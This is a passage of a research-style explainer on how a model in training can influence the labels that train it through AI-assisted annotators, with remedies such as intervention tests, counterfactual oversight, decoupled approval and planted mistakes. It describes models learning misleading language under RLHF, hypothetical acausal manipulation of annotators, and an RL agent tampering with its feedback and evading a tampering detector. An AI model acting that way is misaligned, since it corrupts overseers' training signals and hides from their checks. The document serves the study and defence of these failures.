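*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up on different tasks, reports findings consistent with Wen and colleagues' result. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator score to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including vague "weasel words" and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. On a benchmark of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, between about 4 and 10 percent.

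These results make it plausible that training on ratings can favour convincing mistakes, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the judge can check. None of the experiments gave annotators an assistant during training, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to mislead an assistant too.

### When a model treats a copy's answer as its own choice

A model might also act as though it controlled a label when no directed path runs from its answer to the label. Suppose annotators finish their labels in January with help from a frozen copy of a model, and training starts from the same weights in February. The model's answers in training can't change those labels. But if the model expects the copy to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may take its own answer of 0 as evidence that the copy also answered 0, and that the label is therefore probably 0.

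Rubi and Johannes call a predictor causal if it considers only what its answer can cause. An acausal predictor also considers what its answer is evidence of, including how its copies answer.

The two predictors can choose different answers. In the earlier example, the annotators' adoption rates are 0.3 for answer 1 and 0.8 for answer 0. Before taking its own choice into account, the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the copy having replied 1. The table shows the match rate each predictor would estimate.

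| Predictor | Answer 1 | Answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: the copy's reply stays the same whatever the model answers | 62.75% | 37.25% |
| Acausal: the copy's reply matches the model's answer | 68.5% | 89% |

The causal predictor answers 1 and the acausal one answers 0. The acausal predictor will match 89 percent of the labels if the copy reasoned the same way, but only 31.5 percent if the copy replied 1.

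The acausal argument also depends on how closely the model thinks the two choices are linked. In this example, the model would have to believe there was at least a 55 percent chance that the copy's reply matched its own choice because of this link. Otherwise, it would do better to rely on its original estimate and answer 1. Training changes the weights, and annotators may have reworded the question, so the link could be weaker than the model's origin suggests.

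The model would make this mistake by reasoning about a single choice, and it would need to know about the copy and how annotators used it. Q-learning's mistake came instead from averaging past rewards that were correlated with an action.

Reasoning about copies could matter more for what the assistant says in January. Its reply affects the labels, but those labels are used to compute its successor's loss, not its own. A causal predictor that optimizes only the score for its current answer therefore gains nothing by making them easier to predict. An acausal predictor might do so anyway, because this would be evidence that earlier copies had done the same for it. Rubi and Johannes expect acausal predictors to be better at this kind of subtle, long-term manipulation. The causal diagram would show that the reply affects the successor's loss, but not why the January model would act on that.

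Training may not reveal whether a developer has a causal or an acausal predictor. Rubi and Johannes point out that on historical data the outcome is the same whatever the predictor answers, so a capable acausal predictor could behave just like a causal one. Labels written with help from a frozen copy of the model might expose some of the difference, because training would penalise the model for answering 0 when the copy had replied 1. If both answered 0, training would reinforce that answer regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

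Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal predictors by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this. They would prefer a predictor that ignored both kinds of influence, but they think training is unlikely to produce one without a new method.

Experiments on self-critique and self-preference show that a model and its copy may share errors and tastes. A common cause explains this, so the experiments can't settle whether the model reasons acausally. To test that, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about the copy while keeping the likely label the same, and see whether the model's answer changed.

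## How can a developer test for the path and remove it?

A developer can test for a label path by changing what the assistant shows annotators and checking whether their labels change too. Past labels can't show whether the path exists, because annotators may agree with the assistant even when it doesn't influence them, if something else influences both.

### Changing what annotators see

Suppose the annotators' assistant runs on the weights being trained and answers "the Amazon" to the longest-river question. The developer can use the same three random groups as for measuring adoption rates. The first group sees the model's reply, the second sees a plausible alternative, "the Nile", and the third sees no reply. The first two groups differ only in the reply they see, so comparing their labels gives the numbers required to apply the definition of a control incentive.

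A simpler test is to withhold suggestions from one group, as Schroeder and colleagues did with crowd workers. *The LLM Effect* (2024) made the same comparison with expert annotators. The experts' labels agreed with the language model's 43.9 percent of the time on average without suggestions and 71.5 percent with them, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

Withholding suggestions doesn't show why the labels moved, though. A suggestion may remind annotators of an answer they would have accepted after more thought. If annotators follow an alternative reply about as readily as the real one, they are probably deferring to the assistant.

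The comparison should use the final labels, after any voting or review. If five people vote on each label, all five should see the same reply, because voting can make the group's adoption rate much higher than each member's. Labels from the second group may be wrong by design, so the developer should keep them out of training.

If the assistant is another company's chatbot that reads the trained model's answers, the developer has to change those answers and see how the chatbot responds. The test is much harder if the assistant learned from the trained model's outputs months earlier, because someone would have to retrain the assistant on altered outputs.

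Detecting a small effect takes many labels. Suppose about half of all labels are 1, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 40-point gap takes a few dozen labels per group, a 7-point gap about 800, and a 1-point gap about 39,000.

### What a null result can miss

If the first two groups write similar labels, the assistant's replies had little average effect on these annotators. Individual labels may still depend on the replies, as in the earlier example where annotators contradicted the assistant as often as they repeated it.

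The test can also miss a chatbot that annotators use secretly, because all three groups would have the same hidden help and comparing them would not reveal it. If the developer suspects that annotators are using its own public chatbot, it could add a few questions about something fictional and have the chatbot give a distinctive answer to them. Labels that repeat that answer would show that annotators had consulted the chatbot.

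Raters' habits also change. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters gained less from assistance as they became more experienced, so a result from the first week may not hold in the third month. A developer could detect such changes by keeping a small random group in each condition throughout the project.

High agreement between annotators can't replace the test because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, showing several people the same suggestions is enough to raise their agreement. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in pre-filled labels were more systematic than the errors people made alone.

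A positive result shows that a reply affects the label, but not that training rewards the model for giving that reply.

### Records to keep for each label

The intervention test shows whether replies change labels. A developer needs records to find out which model wrote the replies and whether that model later trained on the labels.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Assistant and exact version | Whether the replies came from the trained model, an earlier checkpoint or an unrelated model |
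| Dates of the reply, the label and the training run | Whether the model in training could have affected the label |
| Everything the assistant received | Whether it saw the trained model's answer |
| The reply, and how the form displayed it | Whether the label repeats the reply |
| Training runs that used the label | Whether the label entered the loss of the model that influenced it |

Schroeder and colleagues provide much of this for their experiment. They give the exact version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview), the prompts and the display formats.

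### Which link each remedy cuts

| Remedy | Link it cuts | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels written without AI | Assistant to annotator | Secret chatbot use |
| Unrelated assistant | Model to assistant | Shared errors, and influence over ratings of the model's own answers |
| Frozen assistant | Later versions of the model to assistant | Influence of the frozen version, and of any current answers it reads |
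| Labels finished before training | Model in training to its own labels | Influence of earlier versions |
| Training only on withheld answers | Scored answer to annotator | Replies to the same question asked again |

Context swapping isn't in the table because it leaves every link in place and only changes which model benefits.

Using two remedies together protects against a mistake in either. For example, a developer might choose another company's chatbot to assist with labeling and also finish labeling before training starts. If the chatbot turns out to have learned from the developer's earlier models, those models may have influenced the labels, but the model now in training could not have.

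### Training only on withheld answers

The last remedy in the table allows labeling to continue while the model trains. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls it counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai explains how it applies to systems that answer questions:

1. The model answers every question it receives.
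2. A random draw then selects some of the questions for training.
3. For each selected question, a protected system holds the answer back while an annotator writes a label.
4. The system compares the two and updates the model.
5. People see the model's answers to the other questions, but the model doesn't train on those questions.

An answer can therefore influence people or affect training, but not both. The draw comes after the answer so that the model can't give one kind of answer in training and another in use. Christiano argues that if the model can't predict the draw, its training questions can't differ noticeably from the rest. The labels also stay up to date, unlike labels collected before training.

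In the earlier example with uneven adoption rates, the model would then do best to give answer 1, which most unaided annotators prefer. But the protected system holds back only one copy of the answer, so an annotator can still put the same question to the same model in a chat window. Rubi and Johannes warned about this leak. Once annotators do this for more than about a third of the selected questions, the model again does better by giving answer 0.

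The path here runs through the model's weights, which produce both the stored answer and the chat reply. The developer therefore has to prevent annotators from using the model, or any assistant that depends on it, while they label selected questions.

Only a small share of the labels needs this protection. If the draw selects 5 percent of 100,000 questions, annotators have to write 5,000 labels without the model's help. Selecting fewer would mean less work for them but give the model less to learn from.

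### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related method for reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor to score the second, called the query action. Training then makes the query action more or less likely, depending on its score.

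Suppose a supervisor gives a useful action 1 point and an action that tampers with the scoring system 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever score is recorded. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the useful action earns 1 point and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time gets the extra 10 points half the time, whichever action the supervisor is asked to score. The useful action then averages 6 points and tampering averages 5, so training favours the useful action.

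The proof for policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, rests on the same cancellation. If δ(k) is the honest score for query k, c is the amount that tampering adds, and π is the policy, the average update is

`E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]`

The last factor is always zero, so tampering has no effect on the average update. This works only if c is the same for every query.

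Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can change by pushing them. A neural network trained on the true rewards provided the supervisor's feedback, which did not include a penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

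| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

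The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval and training each action only on its immediate score. Decoupling then lowered the rate from 18 to 6 percent. Each result averages only two training runs, although tampering rates for the approval methods varied by less than 3 percent between runs.

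The researchers also tried penalising the ordinary agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The agent still tampered in 84 percent of episodes, partly because it learned to move each block a little at a time.

Uesato and colleagues didn't test an assistant that shares the model's weights, and their proof doesn't cover most assisted labeling. An annotator who reads "the Amazon" becomes more likely to approve that particular answer, so the added score depends on the query. The researchers call actions with this effect "self-aggrandizing" and say that they violate the proof's assumption.

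In the example with uneven adoption rates, suppose the model gives answer 1 60 percent of the time. An annotator sees one sampled reply and writes a label, and the developer scores a second, independent sample against it. The label is 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.685 + 0.4 × 0.11, or about 0.46. Training therefore favours answer 0, although unaided annotators prefer answer 1. The labels still reflect what annotators readily accept from the model, even though the second sample didn't affect the label used to score it.

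The problem is more direct if the annotator asks the model to assess the query itself, because the weights that produced the query then help to score it. Decoupled approval would still work if the assistant only raised annotators' scores for all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues suspect decoupled approval may also help when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave this for future research. They also mention that the trained agent could help its own supervisor give better approval, which could bring the label path back.

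### Preventing chatbot use

Several of these remedies depend on annotators staying away from certain assistants. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested how far rules and obstacles can keep workers from using AI. They asked 720 workers on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts, and randomly varied the instructions and the way the abstract was displayed. Workers received no request about AI, a hint to use their own words, or a direct request not to use AI. They saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that disabled copying and pasting.

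A classifier estimated that language models wrote 27.6 percent of summaries when workers were neither asked to avoid them nor obstructed from using them. A direct request not to use them lowered this to 15.9 percent when combined with showing the text as an image, and to 15.8 percent when combined with disabling pasting. The hint alone made no significant difference. If the workers' chatbot had been the model in training, it could still have influenced its own labels through about one summary in six under the strictest measures.

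The measures had other drawbacks. Workers who had received a direct request kept 6.2 percent fewer important keywords, even in summaries that the classifier judged human. Disabling pasting also removes a useful sign of chatbot use. Asking workers afterwards doesn't replace it. The clearest evidence of AI use was impossibly fast work and text copied from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of the 31 workers with such evidence against them admitted using AI.

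These figures date from July 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues noted that chatbots were already beginning to read images and work without copying and pasting, so the same obstacles would probably be less effective now. A locked-down computer might work better, but an annotator could still use a phone.

### Detecting copied labels

For multiple-choice labels, Zhang and colleagues propose scoring annotators by what their answers add to those of a language model. The developer has a language model label the questions, then groups the questions by the model's label. Within each group, an annotator's score rises when they and another annotator give the same answer to the same question, and falls when the two give the same answer to different questions.

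Suppose the language model labels a group of comments "toxic", and honest annotators call 60 percent of them toxic. Two honest annotators agree on the same comment 70 percent of the time, but their answers to two different comments match only 52 percent of the time. Their score is the difference, 18 points. An annotator who copies the language model always answers "toxic" for this group. That answer matches an honest annotator's 60 percent of the time, whether they label the same comment or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

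The researchers tested the method on real labels for offensive comments and for preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4 on every question. The method's average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator outscores a randomly chosen cheat, was between 0.85 and 0.94. On the preference data it was 0.85, and the other methods they tried reached at most 0.70.

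The developer in these tests used the same model as the copiers. When a developer doesn't know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several models and keeping each annotator's lowest score. They also warn that an annotator who mixes their own judgement with the AI's may be hard to catch without checking many answers against known labels.

The method relies on correlations, so it can't establish that the language model controls an annotator's labels. An honest annotator who happens to share the model's opinions would also get a low score. A developer could use low scores to decide whose work to examine, then use the intervention test to see whether the model's replies change those annotators' labels.

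### Paying annotators to check

Accurate labels become expensive as the assistant improves, because annotators who simply accept its answers are usually right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. In its simplest version, an annotator who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the assistant's mistakes at a personal cost of e²/2.

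If the developer pays R for each correct label and the assistant is wrong with probability p, an effort of e raises the annotator's expected pay by p × R × e. The most profitable effort is therefore p × R. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer has to pay 8 per correct label if the assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, but 80 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the assistant's error rate approaches zero.

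The proposed solution is to plant mistakes. The assistant shows a wrong answer on a random share of questions whose answers the developer already knows, and annotators earn a bonus for correcting it. Annotators' most profitable level of effort then equals that share times the bonus, however accurate the assistant is. With planted mistakes on 10 percent of questions and a bonus of 8, annotators make an effort of 0.8, and the developer pays an average bonus of only 0.64 per question.

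Combined with a method for choosing which questions people should label, this cut the budget by about 80 percent on an election survey and 70 percent on protein data, with equally precise estimates. But the tests were simulations without annotators, and they assumed that people respond to pay exactly as the formulas predict, which real annotators may not do. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference, but they didn't test a bonus for catching planted mistakes.

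Planted mistakes also provide part of the intervention test, because the developer changes the reply but keeps the question the same. Suppose annotators accept 20 percent of the planted mistakes and would have given the same wrong answers 5 percent of the time on their own. The adoption rate for those answers is then about 0.16 (0.15 divided by 0.95), so the path is still partly open even though the annotators catch most mistakes.

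The scheme requires the developer to control the assistant and know the right answers, so it doesn't suit subjective questions. If annotators secretly use a chatbot, the developer could instead add questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong, though this changes the mix of questions. Annotators might also recognise artificial errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier.

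### What unassisted labels cost

Labeling without AI doesn't always take longer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unassisted annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 66 to 91 seconds for those who saw suggestions and answered an extra question. Developers have little reason to accept the model's influence on subjective tasks like this one, where nobody can show that assistance makes labels more accurate.

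The choice is harder when assistance clearly helps. At the detection rates Saunders and colleagues measured, raters without a model's critiques would miss another 180 planted flaws in every 1,000 flawed summaries. An unrelated critic, or a frozen one that can't adapt to its effect on the ratings, might keep much of that benefit. The trained model would still influence ratings of its own answers, which is necessary for the ratings to be useful.

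For answer keys, a developer can also allow assistance on most questions and collect unassisted labels for a random sample. Suppose 82 percent of the assisted labels are 1, compared with 62 percent of 1,000 unassisted ones. The developer would know that assistance had raised the share of 1s by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points if the assisted set is much larger. The 1,000 unassisted labels could also serve as a test set, provided the annotators actually worked without assistance.
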